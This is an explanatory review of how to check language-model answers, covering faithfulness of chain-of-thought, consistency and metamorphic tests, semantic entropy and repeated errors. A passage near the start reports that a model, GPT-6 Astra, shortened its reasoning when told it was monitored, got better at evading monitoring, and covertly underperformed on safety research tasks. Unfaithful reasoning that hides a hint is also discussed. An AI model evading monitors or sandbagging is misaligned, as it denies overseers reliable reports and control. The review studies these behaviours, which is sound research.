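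Most of the rates are low, and these models are no longer current. The contradictions could also arise without unfaithful reasoning, since a different word order might lead a model to recall different facts. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts and changed only its argument. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that they could partly predict Llama 3.3's bias towards yes or no from its internal activity before it began to reason.

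In another case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking gave contradictory answers about two Indian films, placing each one later than the other. It always dated the first film to 1999 and changed the date of the second to fit its answer. Its thinking included doubt about the dates 32% of the time, but the answers users would see never did, so reading the thinking would sometimes have helped.

A consistency check exposed all these cases, even though many of the explanations looked sound on their own. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning is often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for confirming a correct one.

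*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 Oxford-led paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues, argues that people shouldn't treat a model's stated reasoning as an explanation of its behaviour without additional evidence. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought treated it that way. They also set a stricter standard for faithful reasoning than most researchers do. The steps must be sound, the conclusion must depend on them, and they must include everything relevant that influenced the conclusion.

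Models can fail this standard even when their answers are right. In one of Barez and colleagues' examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. Researchers also test models by adding a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. Barez and colleagues cite 2025 results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

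*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't mention a hint. A student who sees "C" pencilled in the margin may look harder at C, find a good argument for it and write down only the argument. The argument leaves out part of how the student reached the answer, but the student may still have relied on it.

Reasoning that a model writes after settling on an answer isn't necessarily unfaithful, according to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The paper tests for such cases with a sensitivity analysis in which researchers cut the reasoning short after each sentence and have the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing early on, the later steps probably didn't affect it.

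Reading the reasoning may also become less useful as models change. *Lie to Me* (2026) separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, roughly how well a reader of the reasoning can tell what the model is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In one test, Astra wrote shorter reasoning when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring it.

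OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and judged Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. But thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's successor is even better at evading monitoring in some tests. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts fear that other companies will extend Astra's reported design until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

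### Checking an argument and explaining a decision

A reader may want to know whether a model's argument holds, or why the model reached its conclusion. Only the second question requires the model's stated reasoning to be faithful. If the facts about Charlie and the benefit rule are right, he qualifies, even if the model guessed the answer and made up the argument afterwards. But if a bank's model rejects a loan and gives a sound argument about the applicant's income, the applicant's postcode may still have affected the decision.

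Changing a model's input may be a better way to find out why it behaves as it does than reading its reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, cites an experiment in which OpenAI gave Astra closely matched coding tasks. Astra met about 16% of the hidden grading criteria when OpenAI presented the tasks as AI capabilities work, but about 10% when it presented them as safety research. In most of the sessions where researchers had first noticed such underperformance, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse.

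The two questions are harder to separate for forecasts and research findings because, unlike deductive proofs, these can be weaker when evidence is left out. Suppose a model gives three true reasons why a bill will pass but leaves out two senators who have turned against it. Each reason checks out, but the forecast is too high. Miao and colleagues' reviewers had the same problem, because they didn't see the other analyses that each AI agent had tried.

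### What a fair comparison would need

Published figures for the resources these methods need are hard to compare. Lightman and colleagues needed 800,000 human labels to train their step grader, while the vote they compared it with needed 100 attempts per question and no labels. Automatic labels also take computation. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) lists a method that generated 36.4 million tokens (words or parts of words) to check 3,144 steps, or about 11,600 per step. *NCV*, by contrast, limits a model's verdict to four tokens and repeats each check three times. For sensitivity analysis, Gao and Xiao's AI agents cost a median of $56 per paper.

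The cost per check also depends on how many conclusions a team checks. If labels for a step grader cost $100,000, they add $100 per conclusion for a team that checks 1,000 conclusions and ten cents for one that checks a million.

To settle the dispute, researchers could give three teams the same 1,000 diagnoses, proofs and data analyses, some with errors known only to the organisers. Each team would have $20 per conclusion for labels, computing and people's time. The first team would see the conclusions and the stated reasoning but could not question the model or rerun anything. The second would see only the conclusions but could ask the model related questions and rerun analyses with other data or assumptions. The third could use both approaches and split its budget between them as it liked.

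Each team would then name the 100 conclusions it trusted least, and the organisers would count how many were wrong. VeriCoT caught most of the wrong answers in tax law by flagging nearly everything, and fixing the number at 100 prevents a team from winning that way. A count of wrong answers would miss the benefit of finding flawed reasoning early, so the organisers should also include right answers with flawed reasoning and give the model new cases in which the flaw would matter.

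The organisers would have to repeat the contest with smaller and larger budgets, because reading the steps might be worthwhile at $2 per conclusion but not at $200. If the team without the reasoning matched the mixed team at every budget, and predicted the failures on new cases equally well, there would be little reason to pay people to read the steps of such conclusions.

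## How many errors the checks catch

Even without such a contest, researchers can estimate how many errors a consistency check catches by running it on questions with known answers and counting how many of the wrong answers it flags. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports such a count for the language tests that Terragni's group had built.

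The roughly 561,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 covered four tasks: answering a question about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text.

Most of the rules require the answer to stay the same after a harmless change, such as a typo, a paraphrase or an irrelevant extra sentence. Others require the answer to change, for example after the tester adds a "not". The violation rate was 18% on average but varied widely between rules. The models almost never broke the rule that two sentences can't contradict each other if a third sentence implies both. They did worst when the tester swapped the names in a one-way relation, such as parent and child, and the model should have named the opposite relation. They failed 80% of these tests.

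### Comparison with known answers

The test questions came from datasets that include the right answers, so Cho and colleagues could compare each check's result with the truth about the original answer:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 53% | 27% |
| Check fails | 11% | 10% |

About 37% of the original answers were wrong. The check flagged about 27% of the wrong answers (10 of 37 percentage points) and 17% of the right ones (11 of 64). The four shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

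A pass is therefore very weak evidence that an answer is right. An answer had about a 63% chance of being right before the check and a 66% chance (53 out of 80) after passing it. Even among the original answers that failed, slightly more were right than wrong (11 to 10). Cho and colleagues suggest that checks miss so many errors because a model that gets the original question wrong often makes a similar mistake on the altered one.

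A careful tester could do better than this, because each test in the study applied a single rule to a single answer. The three models are also old, and newer ones may fail in different ways. The failures in the table add up to 21%, more than the 18% average for all tests, so the figures are approximate.

The comparison also doesn't count errors that checks find in answers to the altered question, because the datasets have answers only for the original. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe such a case in *LLMORPH*, a paper about their testing software. They told GPT-4o that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque and asked which geological features glaciers form, using only that information. It correctly answered "unknown". When they added extra spaces to the text, it answered "cirque". Glaciers do carve cirques, but the second answer was wrong because the passage doesn't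 say so. The check therefore found a real error, although the original answer was right.

Finally, the software often used a similarity score to test whether two differently worded answers meant the same thing. Cho and colleagues set the cut-offs so that the software would detect about three quarters of the real violations in a trial sample. The checks therefore missed some contradictions that a human reader would have noticed.

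### The same count within each task

The 27% and 17% figures suggest that a check is at least somewhat more likely to flag a wrong answer than a right one. But the two rates are much closer within each task:

| Task | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 13% | 12% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 21% | 18% |
| Rating how positive a text is | 28% | 27% |
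| Naming the relation between two things | 34% | 31% |

These rates come from rounded figures, so differences of a few points may be due to rounding. Most of the overall gap comes from the last task, in which the models broke the rules most often and 87% of the original answers counted as wrong. If we already know which task an original answer comes from, a single check gives almost no further information about whether that answer is right.

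The 87% is misleading because the dataset gives only one right answer for each pair, though several may be valid. For David Bowie and "Space Oddity", for instance, both "singer" and "author" could be right. Many of the "wrong" answers that passed the checks were probably acceptable.

The checks also caught a smaller share of the best model's errors. They flagged about 28% of Hermes 2's wrong answers, 22% of Llama 3.1's and 19% of GPT-4's. This pattern would be a problem for using such checks on models that outperform humans, though three old models are too few to establish a trend.

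### False alarms

About 62% of the inspected violations were real errors, but the share among all violations could be higher or lower because of how Cho and colleagues chose the sample. They took three violations at random for each combination of model, task and rule, 967 in all (their introduction says 937), so a rule that models seldom break counts as much as one they break constantly. Their *LLMORPH* paper reports that between 0% and 70% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the rule and the task.

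The most common cause was a change to the question that altered its meaning too much or too little. In one test, the software was supposed to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?" and turned "capital" into "apitpul". If a model changes its answer because it no longer understands the question, it hasn't contradicted itself. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review shouldn't change a model's answer about the film's subject, but it may rightly raise the model's score for how positive the review is.

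Other false alarms arose when the software compared answers. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms arose because the software didn't recognise that "unknown" and a longer reply meant the same thing. In the relations task, 24% arose because both answers were valid, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles I and Charles II. A better comparison method could remove many of these, but people would still have to check whether the altered questions mean what they should.

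A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so some violations might have been due to chance. Cho and colleagues repeated all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Counting the first run, 62% failed at least six times out of ten and 28% failed every time, so chance doesn't explain most of the violations.

Repeating a failed test doesn't help much to separate real errors from false alarms. The test failed all ten times for 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false alarms. When the cause was a badly altered question, the figure was 46%, because the model received the same garbled text every time. Cho and colleagues didn't repeat the tests that passed. A model that contradicts itself in three runs out of ten will pass a single test 70% of the time, so running each test once misses some errors that appear only in some runs.

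### Several checks on one answer

Applying more rules to the same answer can catch more errors, but it can also flag more right answers. Suppose ten rules each flag 27% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones. If they flag answers independently, at least one of them will flag 96% of the wrong answers, but also 84% of the right ones. If they all flag the same answers, the rates stay at 27% and 17%. The value of a set of rules therefore depends on how often they flag the same answers and on whether wrong answers get clearly more flags than right ones.

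*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) gives an example in which several checks did better than repetition. A model kept inventing the same false answer, so a method that compares repeated answers gave it a score of only 0.1 for being made up. The paper's own method rewrites the answer in several ways and asks separately whether each version is true. Every version failed, so the answer got the highest possible score, 1.0. This example was chosen to explain the method, so it shows that a set of checks can catch a repeated error but not how often.

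*Latent Coherence*, from October 2026, gives much better evidence on single answers from current models. Its problems have exact solutions, so the paper could measure both how consistent an answer was and how far it was from the truth. In one of them, the model reads reports about whether a textile plant will close. One report comes from a newspaper that may be careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the newspaper's record. In separate sessions, the model gives the chance that the plant closes, the chance that the newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure in each case. The correct figures fit together like this:

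25.8% × 11.4% + 74.2% × 37.4% = 30.7%

The newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The check compares the model's direct answer for the plant's chance of closing with the figure implied by its other answers. It measures the gap in *log-odds*, a scale on which, near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points and a gap of 0.5 is about 12.

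For all seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was over 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less. This link is partly mathematical, because if two figures for the same chance are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

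The paper's averages also allow a rough estimate of coverage. The table shows what share of each model's answers a tester would flag at two thresholds, and what share of the model's total error those answers contain:

| Model | Flagged, gap over 0.5 | Share of error | Flagged, gap over 0.1 | Share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2% | 3% | 28% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3% | 5% | 30% | 56% |
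| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12% | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19% | 44% | 52% | 73% |
| GLM 5.3 | 20% | 41% | 55% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25% | 44% | 59% | 72% |

Flagging answers at random would catch a share of the error about equal to the share of answers flagged. This check does better for every model, so it is more informative than the single rules in Cho and colleagues' study. But for the two most consistent models, the higher threshold catches almost none of the error, and the lower one catches about half but flags nearly a third of the answers.

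The estimates rest on only 130 comparisons per model. A flag doesn't show whether the direct answer or the implied figure is wrong. For Gemini, the direct answer was usually further from the truth, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the implied figure usually was. A user who always replaced the direct answer with the implied figure after a flag would improve some models' answers and make others' worse.

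Simpler checks caught almost nothing on these problems. The models' probabilities for all the possible cases nearly always added up to roughly 100%, with a typical gap of two percentage points or less. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models tested did very well on two simple consistency measures for forecasts. One measure covers related questions, such as whether the price of bitcoin will be above $200,000 and whether it will be above $220,000. But Yuan and colleagues' forecaster often failed equally simple checks, so the number of errors a rule catches on one set of questions may not predict how many it catches on another.

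### Consistency and the accuracy of whole models

Consistency is more useful for comparing models than for judging single answers. Paleka and colleagues measured how well their ten checks predicted the accuracy of 14 forecasters on questions from forecasting websites and 12 on questions based on news articles. Some of these were the same model with different instructions. A correlation of 1 would mean that a forecaster's Brier score got worse in exact proportion to its inconsistency, and 0 would mean no such relation. The table gives the correlations for some of the checks, using the guaranteed profit of a bettor as the measure of inconsistency:

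| Check | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| A, B given A, and both together | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A, B, and both together | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A, B, and at least one of them | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues also used a second measure, which compares the size of a violation with the random variation expected from a forecaster who estimates chances by running simulations. On this measure, the combined correlation was 0.85 for the website questions and 0.66 for the news questions.

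These correlations are uncertain because there are so few forecasters. Assuming the forecasters are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.58 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.85, and about −0.12 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.49. The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 for individual checks, so it may be partly due to luck. But that check did well on both sets of questions and with both measures, perhaps partly because a forecaster can't pass it by answering 50% to everything.

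Stronger models may simply be better at everything, including consistency. To test this, Paleka and colleagues measured how well MMLU, a general exam for language models, predicted the forecasters' accuracy. The correlations were 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency scores predicted accuracy better on both sets, though the betting measure was only slightly better than MMLU on the website questions.

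The link between consistency and accuracy may also depend on the questions. Paleka and colleagues cite an earlier study that found little or no correlation between consistency under rewording and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model should also give a broad consequence a higher probability than the specific fact that implies it. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* found that smaller models did this more often than larger ones. If the larger models are more accurate overall, ranking the models by this test would put them in the wrong order.

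The seven newer models in *Latent Coherence* fit the general pattern. Ranking them by average gap and by average error gives nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. But the differences in accuracy can be much smaller than the differences in consistency. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap was about half of DeepSeek V4-Pro's (0.08 vs. 0.15), while its average error was only slightly smaller (0.34 vs. 0.37).

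A score can rank models well even if it doesn't indicate whether any single answer is right. Suppose one model gets 10% of its answers wrong and contradicts itself on 5% of questions, while another gets 30% wrong and contradicts itself on 15%. The contradiction rates rank the two models correctly. But if each model contradicts itself equally often on questions it gets right and wrong, a contradiction doesn't help a user find the errors. Cho and colleagues' results look similar. GPT-4 broke the fewest rules and had the fewest wrong answers, but within each task the checks flagged right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

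Yuan and colleagues' experiments give another reason not to treat a consistency score as a measure of accuracy. As a comparison for their own method, they moved each set of conflicting forecasts to the nearest consistent set. In their election example, the forecaster gives 40% for a win by at least 1% of the vote and 50% for a win by at least 5%, and the adjustment changes both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the adjustment improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the adjustment makes it less accurate.

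This adjustment removed every violation that Yuan and colleagues measured, but it improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, from about 0.152 to 0.147. They also had a language model without special training rewrite the forecasts, which removed every violation but made the score 4% worse. Some of the remaining score is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster would score above zero on uncertain events. Still, the measured violations accounted for little of the forecasts' error.

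### A measurement that would settle coverage

To measure how many errors a set of checks catches, researchers would have to run every check on each answer and record which ones flag it. They would need questions with carefully reviewed answers, preferably written after the model's training, so that it can't have memorised them. People would also have to confirm that the altered questions mean what they should. Researchers could then report how many wrong and right answers got no flags, one flag, two flags and so on.

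Researchers should report results separately for each model and task, since Cho and colleagues' overall figures didn't show how little the checks revealed within a task. They should also compare the checks with repeating the original question, using the same number of extra questions for both. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the errors were caught because of the checks' rules or because the model gave more answers.

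Such a study is feasible. With 400 wrong answers, the margin of error for the detection rate is at most about five percentage points. A model that is wrong 5% of the time would need to answer 8,000 questions to produce that many. Running twenty checks on each answer, with one altered question per check, would add 160,000 questions, far fewer than the tests Cho and colleagues have already run.

The result would show whether a user can reasonably skip the stated reasoning when an answer passes the checks. Suppose again that the model is wrong 5% of the time. If the set of checks caught 95% of the wrong answers and flagged only 5% of the right ones, about 0.3% of the answers that passed would be wrong. Cho and colleagues' single checks caught 27% of wrong answers and flagged 17% of right ones. At those rates, 4.4% of the answers that passed would be wrong, only slightly less than the 5% without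 any checks.

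## When a model is consistently wrong

Asking a model the same question several times exposes errors that vary between answers but misses errors the model repeats, so how useful the test is depends on how common each kind is. For example, a model asked ten times who designed a little-known bridge may name a different engineer almost every time, or the same wrong one every time.

### Measuring agreement in meaning

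A tester counting how many different answers a model gave has to ignore differences in wording, so that "Paris", "It was Paris" and "in the French capital" count as one answer. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed *semantic entropy*, a measure that does this. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains, the tester samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

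Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. "She was born in Paris" implies "She was born in France", but not the other way round, so these count as different answers. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂, … of the answers, the version of the formula in *HalluScan* (2026) is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms, ten answers that all name the same engineer have an entropy of 0. If five name one engineer, three another and two a third, the entropy is 1.03. Ten different names give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

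*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes semantic entropy as an important indicator of *confabulations*, which are answers that a model makes up. A model should keep giving the same answer if it has learned a fact, but may give different plausible answers if it hasn't. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats high semantic entropy as a sign that the model is switching between incompatible answers. The tester doesn't need an answer key, the model's stated reasoning or a clever related question. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since ten answers make 45 pairs to compare for meaning.

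The method works well on errors that vary between samples. Researchers usually score such detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen right answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on four models with science and trivia questions. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors of this kind.

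### Errors that never vary

Tan and colleagues then tested the same detector on consistent errors. To find these, they took the answer that a model gives with the randomness turned off and sampled 15 more answers with moderate randomness. If the original answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same, they counted it as a consistent error. They paired equal numbers of consistent and varying errors with the same number of right answers, so that the two sets would be comparable. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy on each:

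| Model | Science, varying errors | Science, consistent errors | Trivia, varying errors | Trivia, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

This collapse follows almost directly from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the model never disagreed with itself, so a detector based on disagreement cannot flag them. It can even do worse than guessing, because some right answers vary. Suppose every consistent error and 80% of the right answers have an entropy of 0. The other 20% of right answers then look less reliable than the errors, while the 80% tie with the errors, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

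The results for other detectors are more informative, because the definition of a consistent error doesn't guarantee that they fail. The probability that the model assigned to its own words scored between 0.46 and 0.63 on consistent errors. Asking the model whether its answer was true did somewhat better, at 0.53 to 0.75. The best method that used only the original model was a small classifier trained on its internal activity, which scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the kind of questions it had been trained on and 0.69 to 0.79 on the other kind. So the model's internal activity contains some information about these errors that its answers don't reveal.

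Tan and colleagues also counted both types of error in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. For example, if varying errors fall from 300 to 60 while consistent errors stay at 50, the consistent share of errors grows from 14% to 45%. The model is much more accurate, but repeating the question catches a smaller share of its remaining mistakes. These models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

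The strict definition also leaves out many errors that a user would rarely notice by asking again. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is about 21%. The other 79% of the time, Tan and colleagues would class it as a varying error, although someone who asked the question twice would probably get the same wrong answer both times.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

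Most leading models now write out long reasoning before they answer, which could make their errors either more varied or more alike. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* using Qwen3, an open-weight model that can answer with its reasoning mode on or off. The 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions each answered the same questions in both modes. Comparing two modes of the same model avoids the differences in size and training that usually exist between a reasoning model and an ordinary one.

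Althoubi also tested two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning. The study used six models in total but counts them as eight because it ran two of them in two modes. Each of the eight answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 samples. The problems came from three sets of open-answer maths questions (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice tests (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

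To measure how often errors repeat, Althoubi used a *collision index*, which is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and nₐ of them are the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over all the different wrong answers. Suppose a model gives five wrong answers: 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. The answer 12 contributes 3 × 2 = 6, and the other two contribute nothing because each appears only once. The index is 6 / (5 × 4) = 0.3. We can also count pairs. Five answers make ten pairs, and three of those pairs match.

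The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Problems | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

On multiple-choice tests, some wrong answers will repeat by chance. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, two of them would match a third of the time. The actual match rates are about twice that, even with reasoning off.

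If reasoning made no difference, the chance of a rise in all ten comparisons would be about one in a thousand. But the comparisons use only two sets of weights and aren't fully independent, and several of the individual differences could be due to chance. Althoubi therefore relies more on the finding that both sizes of model showed a rise on all five sets of problems.

The comparison is also weakened by the fact that a model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, and the problems it still gets wrong may be ones that lead any solver to the same mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model gave at least two wrong answers in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. The tenth comparison, AMC with the larger model, had only seven such problems, so its rise, the largest in the table, is the least reliable.

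### Why voting didn't suffer

Repeated errors should make *majority voting*, in which a user samples several answers and keeps the most common one, less reliable. Suppose three of eight answers are right. If the five wrong ones are all different, the right answer wins with three votes. If three of the wrong answers match, as in the example above, the vote is tied, and if all five match, the wrong answer wins.

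But reasoning also makes such cases rarer. Voting almost always succeeds if most of the samples are right, so Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half were. These made up 36.9% of problems on average with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on, and the share fell in all ten comparisons. It includes problems on which no sample was right, which voting can't solve, so voting could decide the outcome on even fewer problems.

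The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, taking a vote among eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reasoned and for those that didn't. When only a minority of the samples were right, the vote still found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. We would expect a difference in this direction if repeated errors hurt voting, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), and Althoubi doesn't claim to have confirmed that they do.

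Agreement also remained a useful warning sign. With reasoning on, the AUROC of agreement on the four sets other than MATH-500 fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one, still far above guessing. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that looked more confident, but this was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and problem set.

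This is a single-author preprint that used small and medium-sized open models and only eight samples per problem, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figures. In its favour, Althoubi wrote down sixteen predictions before running the analyses that tested them, and reports that five were wrong. The study also compares one set of weights in two modes, which is a better test of what reasoning does than comparing different models.

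### Tuning and confident errors

The training that turns a language model into an assistant may also make it repeat its errors. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues compared five *base* models, trained mainly to continue text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. They asked the models 22,267 trivia questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Each base model made between 38 and 104 of these confident errors, while each tuned version made between 560 and 2,061. Two annotators checked 500 of the tuned models' answers that had been counted as confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false, such as the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

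Tuned models are also more confident when they are right. In one series of Llama 3.1 models, confident right answers rose from 6.5% to 24.6% of all answers during tuning, while confident errors rose from 0.28% to 3.83%. The share of confident answers that were wrong grew from about 4% to 13%. A user who trusts only confident answers would get many more of them from the tuned model, but would also be misled more often.

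Huang and colleagues then sampled ten new answers to the questions behind these errors, with fairly high randomness. They report that 68.4% of the errors persisted, meaning that the model gave the same false answer again. The figure comes from Mistral 7B and covers only errors that already had at least 95% confidence, about a tenth of that model's errors in the preprint's main results. More randomness made the false answers less persistent but seldom produced the right ones. At the highest setting in the detailed results, 44% of the errors persisted, and the right answer appeared only about 12% of the time.

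The preprint also reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for tuned ones. The 0.51 may not cover all questions, since the near-chance figures for individual models, 0.535 and 0.516, cover only answers with at least 95% confidence. Selecting such answers removes most of the variation that semantic entropy measures, much as Tan and colleagues' definition does. If 0.51 covers all questions, it is hard to reconcile with Althoubi's results, where the entropy of sampled answers scored 0.83 to 0.88 for eight tuned models.

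The preprint's accuracy figures are also inconsistent. In the main results, tuning lowers Mistral 7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, but in the breakdown by question set, accuracy rises on both sets. The increase in confident errors is large enough that it would probably remain if such mistakes were corrected. There is less reason to trust the 0.51 figure until someone reproduces it.

### Questions that produce repeated errors

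How often errors repeat also depends on the questions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 older open models the same multiple-choice questions several times, changing only details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. On Med-HALT, a medical test, the chat version of Llama 2 13B was right about 35% of the time under every variation, yet it changed its answer to about 60% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, most of the models' errors stayed the same.

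One medical question describes a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different answers when the options changed order. Its chat-trained version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who reordered the options and asked again might notice a problem with the first model, but the second model's answers would give no such warning.

A likely explanation is that models guess when they haven't learned an answer and repeat a wrong answer when they have learned it. If so, agreement among a model's answers is most misleading on questions that many people get wrong, because the model has probably read the same mistake many times.

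Ganesh and colleagues also tested four error detectors on three sets of questions. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the average detector score differed significantly between answers that stayed the same and answers that changed. Only six combinations showed a significant difference between right and wrong answers, and none of those six was on TruthfulQA. They conclude that these methods detect consistency rather than correctness.

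That conclusion is fair for TruthfulQA but too strong in general. On Med-HALT, where errors mostly scatter, three of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. Multiple-choice tests also make detectors look worse than they are, because weak models get many answers right by luck. Althoubi estimates that 53% of Gemma 3 12B's right answers on GPQA-Diamond were lucky guesses, and no measure of a model's uncertainty can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Ganesh and colleagues tested only basic detectors and compared average scores, so they may have underestimated how well the detectors work on individual answers.

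### Consistency and clinical mistakes

If a model can be consistently wrong, a more consistent model may not be safer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) studied this with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They define self-consistency as a model approving its own work, rather than repeating an answer. For example, they had a model rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had it answer the new question. If it picked anything else, it had contradicted itself.

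They ran twelve such tests on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attacks. They then measured how often each model repeated mistakes from a collection that physicians had confirmed, and compared the two results for 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept. After they adjusted for scores on a medical exam, the more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes. The effect is moderate. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, a model that scores 0.2 higher has about 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake, which would raise a 30% chance to about 35%.

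This evidence is weaker than the 440 pairs suggest, because they come from only ten models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for correlated errors within each model as well as within each concept, the p-value rose from below one in a million to 0.036. Even that may be too low, since the usual correction is unreliable with so few groups. The ten models also aren't independent cases, since four come from OpenAI and two each from Anthropic and Google. With ten independent models, a simple correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

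Consistency may help someone compare models but not judge a single answer, as in Cho and colleagues' tests. Mancoridis and Hitzig found no significant link within a single model between consistency on a concept and mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66), although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate link.

The correlation also doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. Some models may tend to say yes, which would make them approve their own work more often and might also make them less critical in clinical cases. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency. The correlation also became much weaker when they removed one test, in which a model writes a right answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. Many of the clinical mistakes about triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) are also omissions,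 such as advice that leaves out a safety warning, so the correlation may come mainly from models that accept incomplete answers.

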